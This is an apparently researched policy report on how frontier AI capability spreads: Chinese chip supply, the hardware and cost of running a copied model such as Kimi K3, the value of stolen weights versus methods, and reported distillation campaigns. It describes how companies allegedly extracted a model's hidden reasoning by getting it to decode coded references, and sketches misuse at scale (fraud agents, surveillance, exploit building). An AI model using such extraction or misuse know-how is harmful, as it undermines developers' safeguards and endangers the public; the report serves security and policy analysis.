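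Cunningham estimates that the final run took about 33 days. LongCat performs at about the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models. Meituan disclosed that its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which suggests they were Ascend 910Bs or something similar. If they were 910Bs, some may contain Taiwanese silicon. Blablová and Rahman report that TSMC made more than two million logic dies for that chip, which went to Huawei's shell companies. The run is therefore better evidence that Chinese engineers can train a large model on Huawei-class hardware than that Chinese factories can supply the chips.

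DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that it used them for some of the training. According to a leaked transcript, its founder told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference, but puts the ratio for frontier training at eight or ten to one. DeepSeek had earlier tried to train another model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, but returned to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run.

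Public records do not show how common such training is. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found only one notable developer, Zhipu, that disclosed using Ascend chips in its training documents. But the developers of at least 40 per cent of top models gave no indication of what hardware they had used.

Cunningham also considered Kimi K3, the open-weight model that trailed the closed frontier by 95 days. A final training run of that size would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, compared with five days on the same number of Nvidia GB300s. The whole project might need 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's chips for much of a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so a few such projects look possible if Huawei concentrates its supply on them. The shortage limits how many developers can train models of this size at once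 and how much computing is left for customers.

### Whether controls speed up substitution

Critics of export controls worry that the controls give Huawei customers it would otherwise have lost to Nvidia. Nvidia had 66 per cent of China's market for AI processors in 2024, and analysts at Bernstein think its share could fall to about 8 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Beijing has contributed to Nvidia's loss of customers by telling technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. According to Epoch AI, the extra customers could help Huawei improve its products, because more developers would use its chips, find faults in its software, and help its engineers design better chips.

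Chinese suppliers are also attracting money and reporting progress. ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT. According to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026), Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller chip designer, reported that its newest chip beat Nvidia's H200 on selected measures.

Extra customers help Huawei only if it can make enough chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has put off overseas sales because it cannot meet demand at home. China's government also named hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan, five years before the United States restricted AI chip exports, so it would probably have supported domestic chips even without the restrictions.

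The controls slow Huawei's manufacturing, which lacks machines and memory, though they probably speed up its progress in software and design, where it benefits from more users. Manufacturing is the tighter limit today, which suggests the slowing effect has been larger so far. That could change if China learns to make EUV machines or stack large chips reliably.

### Comparison with nuclear suppliers

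Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, controls equipment and materials with both civilian and nuclear-weapons uses, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a 2019 count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of these items. AI chips are easier to control in this respect, because governments have fewer companies to license and watch, and most are in the United States or allied countries. Belfield expected the concentration to last because it took decades and trillions of dollars to build.

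But the two counts use different standards. Equipment that could enrich uranium decades ago still can, whereas the count for AI chips includes only companies at the current frontier. Counting suppliers of any useful AI chip adds Huawei, Cambricon, Iluvatar CoreX, Biren and several others, with SMIC among the manufacturers. Cambricon alone shipped an estimated 142,000 chips in 2025. CXMT and its smaller rival XMC raise the number of HBM makers from three to five. These newcomers are at least easy to notice. *How to Catch a GPU* judges that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

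## The hardware needed to run a copied model

Using a copied model takes far fewer chips than training a successor, but the argument from cheap copying rests on the stronger assumption that anyone with a copy can use it. Kimi K3 is a good model for testing this assumption. Moonshot AI published its weights in July 2026, when it scored just behind the leading closed models on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Chip companies and users have since documented the hardware needed to run it.

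A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips read weights from memory and multiply them by numbers that represent the text so far. The memory must therefore be large enough to hold the weights, and its bandwidth, the amount of data it can deliver per second, must be high enough to supply the weights used for each token. Calculating speed matters most when the model processes a long prompt, because the chips can then handle many tokens each time they read the weights.

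### Fitting Kimi K3 into memory

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with about 2.8 trillion weights, but it uses only 104 billion of them for any one token. Nearly every layer contains 896 blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks 16 of them for each token. Other weights, including the attention layers that relate each token to earlier ones, are used for every token. AMD (2026) added up the published files and got 1,561 GB. The experts account for 1,446 GB of this, even though Moonshot stores them at only about four bits per weight and most of the other weights at 16.

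All the experts have to stay in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

| Server | Total memory | Left over after the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 chips of 288 GB (Nvidia B300, AMD MI355X) | 2,304 GB | 743 GB |
| 8 chips of 192 GB | 1,536 GB | 25 GB too little |
| 16 chips of 192 GB | 3,072 GB | 1,511 GB |
| 24 chips of 80 GB (Nvidia H100) | 1,920 GB | 359 GB |

A chip's usable memory can be smaller than its nominal figure. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists Nvidia's B200, nominally a 192 GB chip, at 180 GB. According to a user's summary on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for Kimi K3, vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs at least 16 B200s to run the model. Yotta Labs (2026) concluded that Kimi K3 needs a cluster of several servers, which is true with 192 GB chips but not with 288 GB ones.

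In AMD's set-up for Kimi K3, each of eight 288 GB chips holds 205 GB of weights. This is slightly more than an eighth of the total because every chip keeps its own copy of some parts. The model also needs memory for its context, the text it is working on. Many models store intermediate results for every earlier token in every layer, which takes a lot of memory in long sessions. Kimi K3 does this in only 24 of its 93 layers, and the other 69 keep a summary of fixed size. A context of a million tokens therefore adds about 15 GB per chip, leaving just under a quarter of the memory free. AMD published working instructions on 27 July, after running the model through all 1,319 questions of a school mathematics test.

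Older chips also work, but it takes more of them. A user in the discussion *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3* says the model needs about 21 H100s, in line with Sastry and colleagues' estimate of a few dozen chips.

### How fast one copy can run

Bandwidth sets a ceiling on speed. By AMD's file sizes, each token requires the chips to read about 26 GB of experts and about 111 GB of other weights, or 137 GB in all. Multiplying 104 billion active weights by half a byte gives only 52 GB, but that treats the 16-bit weights as if they took four bits. Each MI355X can read 8 TB per second, so eight can read 64 TB per second:

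64,000 GB per second ÷ 137 GB per token ≈ 470 tokens per second

AMD's arrangement duplicates some parts of the model on every chip, so each chip reads about 27 GB per token instead of 17 GB. This lowers the ceiling to just under 300.

Ordinary computer memory is much slower. A post on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page proposed running Kimi K3 on a second-hand server with 1.5 TB of memory and two AMD processors that together read 300 to 340 GB per second. Each token requires reading 137 GB, so the server could produce at most 2.2 to 2.5 tokens per second. The poster, who had not yet built the machine, predicted 3 to 6, assuming that two old graphics chips with a combined 64 GB of memory could hold everything except the experts. By AMD's figures, those parts take up more than 110 GB. Compressing them to four bits would make them fit and would raise the maximum speed to about six tokens per second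 even without the graphics chips, but it would somewhat reduce quality.

Large servers also run well below their ceilings. According to a summary of vLLM's tests, Nvidia's GB300 chips, which have the same bandwidth as AMD's, generate 118 tokens per second for each user. That is about a quarter of the ceiling, if the test used eight chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found a similar shortfall when it fitted a mathematical model of inference to 111 test runs of an earlier Kimi model. In that fit, the chips achieved about 30 per cent of their rated bandwidth, and each token took a further 5 milliseconds. At very high speeds, the main cause of the shortfall is the time chips spend starting and synchronising many small programs, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*.

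Operators can recover some of the lost speed with speculative decoding. A small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them in one pass, so it reads its weights once for several tokens. In vLLM's tests, this raised the speed to 370 tokens per second.

### The price of one copy and of a thousand agents

AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server, an eight-chip machine to run Kimi K3 would cost $400,000.

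Renting is much cheaper than buying for occasional use. In *Kimi K3*, the rental company Vast.ai offers the kind of eight-chip B300 server that can run the model. Three servers with eight H100s each would cost $36 to $72 an hour at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, and eight newer chips probably cost about the same to rent. At 118 tokens per second, an answer that needs 100,000 tokens of reasoning, about the length of a novel, takes 14 minutes and costs $8 to $17.

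Agents, meaning continuously running sessions of a model, can share servers because the chips can read a weight once and apply it to many agents' tokens. Suppose that each agent has 128,000 tokens of context and writes 35 tokens per second, roughly the slowest speed that Epoch AI considers acceptable. A thousand agents will together use nearly all the experts, so each pass reads the full 1.56 TB of weights, plus about 2.2 TB of stored context (2.2 GB per agent). At 35 passes per second, this requires about 130 TB per second of useful bandwidth, or about 55 chips at 30 per cent efficiency.

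By the same method, an eight-chip server could run only about 15 agents at that speed. The larger system supports nearly ten times as many agents per chip because more agents share each read of the weights. A holder with little hardware therefore also runs fewer agents per chip.

The figure of 55 chips covers only writing. Agents also read files, web pages and the results of their own actions, which takes a lot of computation. Long sessions can also fill the fast memory, which forces operators to move stored context to ordinary memory or disk, as SemiAnalysis describes. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for deploying Kimi K3, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*. Epoch AI's fuller calculation, which includes reading, implies about 240 chips for a thousand agents using Kimi K2.6 with contexts of 128,000 tokens. Kimi K3 uses about three times as many weights per token,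 so the same workload might need up to 800 chips, although its more compact way of storing context should reduce that. The table's range is therefore 64 to 800 chips.

| Use of Kimi K3 | Chips | Purchase price | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 8 | $400,000 | $36–72 |
| 1,000 agents at once | 64–800 | $3.2–40 million | $290–7,200 |
| 1 million agents at once | 64,000–800,000 | $3.2–40 billion | $290,000–7.2 million |

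Hardware therefore does little to stop the holder of a copied model from getting a single answer, or from running a handful of agents for a few days. It is a strong barrier to running a million agents, which need at least a large data centre. At the upper end of the range, they would need more than half as many chips as Huawei is likely to make in 2026, and Huawei's chips are much slower. Electricity also limits use at this scale, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis now rates systems by how many agents they support per megawatt.

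### Running the model on less hardware

Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits, which rounds it to one of a small set of values. If Kimi K3 used 16 bits throughout, it would take 5.6 TB and need 20 of the 288 GB chips instead of eight. Rounding usually makes a model less accurate. Moonshot reduced this loss of accuracy by adapting the model to four-bit weights during the later stages of training, according to *How to run Kimi K3 locally*.

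Users can compress the model further, but it has not been trained for this. Storing each expert weight in two bits would shrink the files to about 840 GB, which would fit on eight Nvidia H200s with 141 GB each. Each of these weights could then take only four values. The lost precision is likely to matter most in long chains of reasoning, where one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

Using only a few experts per token mainly helps with bandwidth. If Kimi K3 used every weight for every token, the eight-chip server could generate at most 41 tokens per second instead of 470, and the old CPU server would take about five seconds per token. The saving shrinks when many agents share a server, because together they use most of the experts. Idle experts also still occupy memory. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) notes that sparse experts don't reduce the resources needed for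 long contexts. A model that used all 2.8 trillion weights for every token would probably be more capable, though far more expensive to train.

Offloading moves part of the model from the AI chips' fast memory to ordinary memory. The complete server in the Hugging Face post was priced at $6,230 to $9,150, but other users called this unrealistic. One estimated that 1.5 TB of newer memory alone would cost about $50,000. Another had seen older 128 GB modules sold second-hand for about $1,800 each, or roughly $22,000 for twelve. Even at the higher prices, the machine would cost a fraction of what an eight-chip AI server costs. Its main drawback is speed. At 2.3 tokens per second, the 100,000-token answer would take 12 hours instead of 14 minutes.

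Offloading is more practical with smaller models. One user in the same discussion reported running DeepSeek V4 Flash, compressed to about two bits per weight, at about 15 tokens per second on two server processors. Adding two gaming graphics cards raised the speed to more than 30.

Someone on a tight budget can also choose a model that fits on one chip. Using data through August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real gap may have been somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks.

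### Growth in the capacity to run agents

The hardware for large-scale use is becoming more plentiful. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the total calculating speed of its AI chips, in FLOP per second, grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of calculating speed therefore supported about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. The estimate uses an index, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), that compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by their calculating speed.

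H100-equivalents measure only calculating speed, so a government limit on chips set in H100-equivalents would allow more agents to run each year as memory and the links between chips improve.

Growth also makes harmful use at scale harder to prevent. If a project needs 1 per cent of the world's inference capacity today, it will need about 0.2 per cent after another year of growth at the same rate. Inspectors would then have to detect a diversion a fifth as large relative to the legitimate market.

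Growth in supply will not necessarily make chips cheap or leave them idle soon, because demand is growing too. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that token use was rising about 10-fold a year, faster than its own estimate of supply growth (3.4-fold) or Li's later figure. Epoch AI put potential demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. Nvidia's Blackwell chips could supply 20 billion tokens per second with short contexts but only 500 million with contexts of 128,000 tokens, so a shortage is most likely in long tasks, such as those agents do. The demand figures are rough because Epoch AI derived them partly from reports of heavy use at Apple and Meta, and because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large the models now in use are.

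A shortage of this kind is weaker protection than a chokepoint because it raises the price of running agents but does not stop buyers who can pay.

The price might not stay high either. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many agents the resulting chips could run. They got tens to hundreds of millions on the most capable current models, or about 1.9 billion on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. Working day and night, the agents on the most capable models would put in as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Li and Bye are unsure whether there will be enough work for them all. If there isn't, owners of idle chips would have a reason to rent them out cheaply, which would make large-scale misuse cheaper.

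### Which harms need scale

Some harms require only one good answer from a model, such as a working attack on common software or the solution to a problem that has held up someone trying to make a biological weapon. That answer is information, so it is as easy to copy as the model's weights.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of this kind. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. At the rental prices above, $1,000 pays for 14 to 28 hours on a server that can run Kimi K3, and limits on bulk chip sales would not prevent use on that scale.

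Other harms depend on running many agents. A fraud operation might want agents to hold separate conversations with a million victims, and a government might want to replace a large research staff with agents. One rented server running about 15 agents would be of little use for either. For mass break-ins, a single server may be enough to find the flaw, but attacking thousands of networks before their owners install the fix can take many agents. More chips can also help find a single good answer, because they allow more attempts.

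Surveillance needs less hardware than the number of people watched might suggest, because models read text much more efficiently than they write it. A government that used Kimi K3 to read 10,000 tokens a day from each of a billion people would need about 3,700 AMD chips, costing about $185 million, even if the chips ran the whole model at their fastest four-bit rate with the 65 per cent efficiency that Epoch AI found for calculation. Reading the same amount from each of a million people would take about four chips' worth of calculation, which a single eight-chip server could handle.

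## The skill, data and integration work that weights do not include

Besides the weights, people who run Kimi K3 have Moonshot AI's published advice on deploying the model and software from AMD and vLLM's developers that runs it. A thief who copied the weights of an unreleased model would not have this help, and would need much more to train a successor.

| What the thief lacks | What it is for | Possible substitutes |
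|---|---|---|
| Details of the architecture | Running the model at all | Clues in the file; stolen code |
| Serving software | Running the model quickly for many users | Free programs such as vLLM, after adaptation |
| Tools around the model | Long tasks, such as writing software | Free or rival tools |
| Training data and practice environments | Training a successor | Paid experts; distillation |
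| Unpublished methods | Training a successor cheaply | Papers, leaks, new staff, experiments |
| People who know why the developer made its choices | Fixing failures and deciding what to try next | New staff; trial and error |

### Getting an unfamiliar model to work

A weights file reveals much about a model's design. The forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* points out that the file lists every block of weights with its size and probably a descriptive name. It may not identify the activation function, a simple formula that transforms the numbers inside each layer. If the model uses a standard formula throughout, a thief could try the common ones and keep whichever gives the best results.

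Novel designs are harder to reconstruct. One contributor guessed that the work could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many unpublished ideas the model contains, but that range is too wide to be much use as an estimate. The contributor gave the example of Google's Gemma. Developers who wanted to run it had a faulty implementation and a paper describing the design, and they still needed considerable effort to get the model working properly. But a server needs both the weights and the code to run a model, so a thief who reaches one can probably take at least part of the other.

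A model's usefulness also depends on its harness, the software that lets it run commands, edit files and keep working through a long task. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests, but they judge that Opus gave users a better experience and credit Anthropic's harness. Lacking a harness would do little to stop someone who steals a model's weights, because a harness can work with other companies' models. Some DeepSeek customers already use DeepSeek's models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

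### Tacit knowledge and the atomic bomb

Some of what a developer knows is not in any file. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) distinguishes explicit from tacit knowledge (definitions quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store and copy it. Nobody has written tacit knowledge down, and perhaps nobody can. People learn it, as they learn to ride a bicycle, by practice or from someone who already has it.

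The best-known case in Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* is the Soviet bomb. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States was about to test. Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain's attempt to copy the bomb also took longer than the original project, even with help from scientists who had worked on it. Decades later, American designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they told Mackenzie and Spinardi that they still needed human judgement. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States.

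Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet delay is an imperfect measure of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry after a devastating war. They also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

Fuchs's description of the bomb resembles a recipe for training a model. A weights file is more like a finished bomb, since it works even if its owner doesn't know why the designers made it that way. Tacit knowledge should therefore matter much less for using a stolen model than for building the next one.

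Even when building their own systems, AI developers have copied one another much faster than bomb designers did. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several companies produced their own reasoning models within months. Knowing that something is possible helps, and AI researchers can also test many guesses with small experiments, exchange working code, and take what they know to a new employer.

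These copiers were already experts, however, so their speed is weak evidence of how a newcomer would do. Experts can struggle too. DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. MiniMax and Z.ai have learned from others but have still had to pay for their own experiments.

### RAND's study of algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines how AI companies could keep their methods secret. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some apply before or during the main training run, such as a better architecture or a way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after that run, or make it faster or more capable in use. The definition excludes model weights,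 raw data and general knowledge that is already public.

A thief can use stolen weights at once, but an insight can improve every model the thief trains from then on. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had learned this method before its publication could have used it on one model after another, but only with the necessary chips, data and engineers. A small group would therefore usually gain more from stolen weights, while a well-equipped competitor might gain more from the methods.

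Insights are also harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few secure servers, but an insight may exist in code, documents, messages and employees' memories. Many insights are short enough to pass on in conversation. Experts at RAND's workshop said even the core idea of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal.

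Twenty experts helped to assess 44 methods of attack and five classes of attacker, ranging from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to a state operation with about 1,000 people, $1 billion and years to work. Even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords or careless former employees. The experts worried most about human sources, including staff who reveal too much in casual conversation or conference talks. A company's own AI coding assistant can also leak secrets if it has access to the whole codebase and shows restricted work to the wrong employee.

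The study sets out five levels of protection, one for each class of attacker. Its main principle is compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that few people know a whole method. The first two levels are ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of data, separate networks and a programme to detect disloyal insiders. The top two may require shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might need those levels to start planning now, because buildings and vetting programmes take years and may need government help.

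The levels leave each company to decide which insights to protect. The strictest measures would slow a company's own research, which depends on people sharing ideas. The levels also rest on expert judgement, and nobody has tested whether they would keep a major AI method secret. Even a company that guards its methods reveals some insights to everyone when it releases a product. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company makes an advance and its rivals work out from the outside how to reproduce it.

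### Distillation as a substitute for data and skill

A rival can also learn from a model's answers. In the original form of distillation, the student model learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to models online do not normally reveal enough for this, so rivals train on the text that the models write. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, describes how this works in practice:

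1. The developer collects prompts, often about a million, that cover the skills it wants. Finding good ones is now often the hardest part.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
3. It filters out poor answers.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved text token by token.
5. It improves the student with reinforcement learning.

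Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can replace a good deal of expert labour. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) draws on experience of distilling models at the AI company Zyphra. American developers pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have specialists in mathematics, medicine or finance solve problems and write down their reasoning. A rival can get much of the same quality far more cheaply by distilling those developers' models. Distillation can even transfer a kind of tacit knowledge, because the student model learns from examples rather than stated rules.

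The last step is different because the student has to learn mainly from its own attempts. The developer needs practice environments that the student can't cheat in, and graders that make few mistakes. Beren considers these a more serious obstacle than a shortage of examples. The earlier steps take skill too. Lambert reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. His February 2026 Interconnects essay, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, notes that some teachers unexpectedly make the student worse.

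Someone with stolen weights could distil the model more thoroughly than a customer could, because they would see its full output probabilities and any hidden reasoning, and no company could cut off their access. They would still need chips to generate the answers used to train the new model.

### What American companies have documented

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's September report attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

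According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the exchanges for training. Claude normally returns a coded reference in place of its raw reasoning. The two companies saved these references and, in new sessions, got Claude to turn them back into readable text.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported a similar effort, starting in early July, to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot but, as Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, offered no hard evidence. By October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that Chinese developers had turned to distilling OpenAI's newest model.

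All these counts come from the companies that made the accusations, and SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* cautions that nobody has independently verified the figures it collects. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations on 9 September and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

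### How much distillation explains

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, makes the strongest claim, that distillation is the core of Chinese companies' development strategy. Lambert and Beren think distillation helps but is not the main source of progress.

Part of Lambert's case in February concerned volume. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That was enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used about 20 billion at the equivalent stage. He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, but its July total was about 80 times as large, so this argument no longer applies to DeepSeek. If Alibaba's exchanges were of similar length, they totaled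 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

Beren also argues that distillation matters less now that reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no distilled examples. He describes the method as less efficient and the result as slightly odd, but it worked. The test was not perfectly clean, because ordinary web text contains some output from other models.

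The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to matter. Anthropic says that most of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded went to its Opus models. The agencies' chronology is unreliable in at least one other place. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but both models came out months after R1 and could only have contributed to later versions.

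Epoch AI's estimate falls between these positions. It estimates that distillation reduces compute several-fold, but probably not tenfold. One piece of evidence is that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one of several improvements and so probably accounted for only part of that reduction. Another is that people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, a distilled and probably much smaller model, only about 56 per cent of the time, although GPT-5 mini does worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

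Both sides have an interest in the answer. American developers would benefit from restrictions on their rivals, while Lambert and Beren both build models with distilled data. A proper test would compare similar developers with and without access to American models, and no such comparison exists. SCSP accepts that benchmark scores can't separate Chinese engineering from the effects of distillation. On this evidence, losing access would probably slow Chinese developers most in areas where American models have just moved ahead, but not stop their progress.

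### When AI supplies the expertise

AI agents can now do much of the work needed beyond the weights themselves. Anthropic found that Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal infrastructure and reinforcement-learning environments, and to research model architecture. Z.ai used Claude to write training tasks, solutions and tests, and to grade other models' answers. The US agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code to write and refine its internal software. These cases show that developers find the help worthwhile, but they don't show how many engineers it replaces.

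A thief could not use a stolen model to write the software needed to run it, but could use an open-weight model instead. The work suits AI agents because they can quickly check that the model still gives sensible answers and measure whether a code change makes it faster. Choosing which experiments deserve scarce chips is harder to automate, since the results may take weeks and be difficult to interpret. Tacit knowledge is likely to matter longest there. The bomb designers' experience with simulation programs is only limited evidence that this knowledge will remain necessary, because those programs tested designs that people had thought of, whereas an AI agent can also propose a design and revise it after a failure.

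Better agents therefore lower the skill needed to use a given stolen model. They help less if the thief wants to keep up with the frontier, because leading developers also have agents, often better ones, and more chips to run them on. Epoch AI expects this advantage could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing power stays the same.

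## How fast a given AI capability gets cheaper and spreads

Whatever the leading developers' models can do today will cost less next year, and other people will get models that can do it too, even if the leading developers pull further ahead. Three measures track this. The cost to train is what a developer pays for a new model that reaches a fixed level of capability. The cost to run is what a user pays for a fixed piece of work, such as one exam answer, from a model at that level. The capability lag of open-weight models is the number of months by which they trail the frontier.

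The cost of an AI capability and its spread can change independently. If a company halves the price of a closed model, the capability gets cheaper, but people still can't download the model.

A simple formula describes how the two costs fall:

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

C₀ is the starting cost, t is the number of years since then, and r is the factor by which the cost falls each year. If r is 6, something that costs $60 today will cost $10 in a year and $1.67 in two. The cost halves every ln 2 ÷ ln r years, which is 7.6 months if r is 3, 4.6 months if r is 6, and 3.2 months if r is 13.

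### The cost to train

Training gets cheaper because chips do more operations per dollar and better methods need fewer operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites estimates of yearly gains of about 1.3-fold from chips and 3-fold from methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year for methods. The newest estimate, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), is about 6-fold.

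To measure progress at a fixed capability, researchers have to compare models that took different tests, since most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores and this equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The slope, a, sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if results from other models link their tests. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so researchers can then compare how much compute models released at different times needed to reach the same capability.

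The method simplifies capability to a single number. Claude models did better than the method predicted on a software test and worse on one that used images, while Gemini models did the opposite.

Comparing just two models is a poor way to estimate how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. By Epoch AI's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scored 142.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in February 2025. Three months later, an updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2 with an eighth of the compute. Over a year, that pace would cut compute almost 4,000-fold, far more than any study of many models has found.

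Multiplying the gains from methods and chips gives the fall in dollar cost. The table starts from a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which costs $100 million to $210 million on rented chips, and assumes that chips improve 1.3-fold a year.

| Yearly gain from methods | Combined r | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.6 | $38–81 million | $15–31 million |
| 3-fold | 3.9 | $26–54 million | $7–14 million |
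| 6-fold | 7.8 | $13–27 million | $1.6–3.5 million |

These figures leave out the cost of research, data and staff. They also depend on rental prices falling as chips improve, which may not happen during a shortage.

Researchers disagree about how much of the gain from better methods depends on scale. Some methods save the same fraction of compute in every run. Others save a larger fraction in larger runs, as the transformer does compared with the recurrent networks it replaced. Suppose an old method needs X FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs X^0.9. The new method cuts compute 100-fold for a run that used to take 10²⁰ FLOP, but about 316-fold for one that used to take 10²⁵. Measuring progress only in the largest runs would give the second figure. If much of the sixfold gain depends on scale in this way, training gets cheaper more slowly for a developer that can afford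 only small runs.

Other evidence suggests that training compute falls faster for developers who follow the leaders. One informal analysis tracked this decline among models within narrow bands of capability. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was close to 60-fold. Part of this saving depends on copying work that the leaders have already paid for. Estimates range from 2-fold to 60-fold a year, which is too wide a range to predict confidently what a given model will cost to reproduce in two years.

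### The cost to run

The cost of running AI at a given level of capability has fallen faster than most estimates of the fall in training costs. Roodman (2026) estimated in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, that running costs have fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. The estimate is based on the lowest available cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess.

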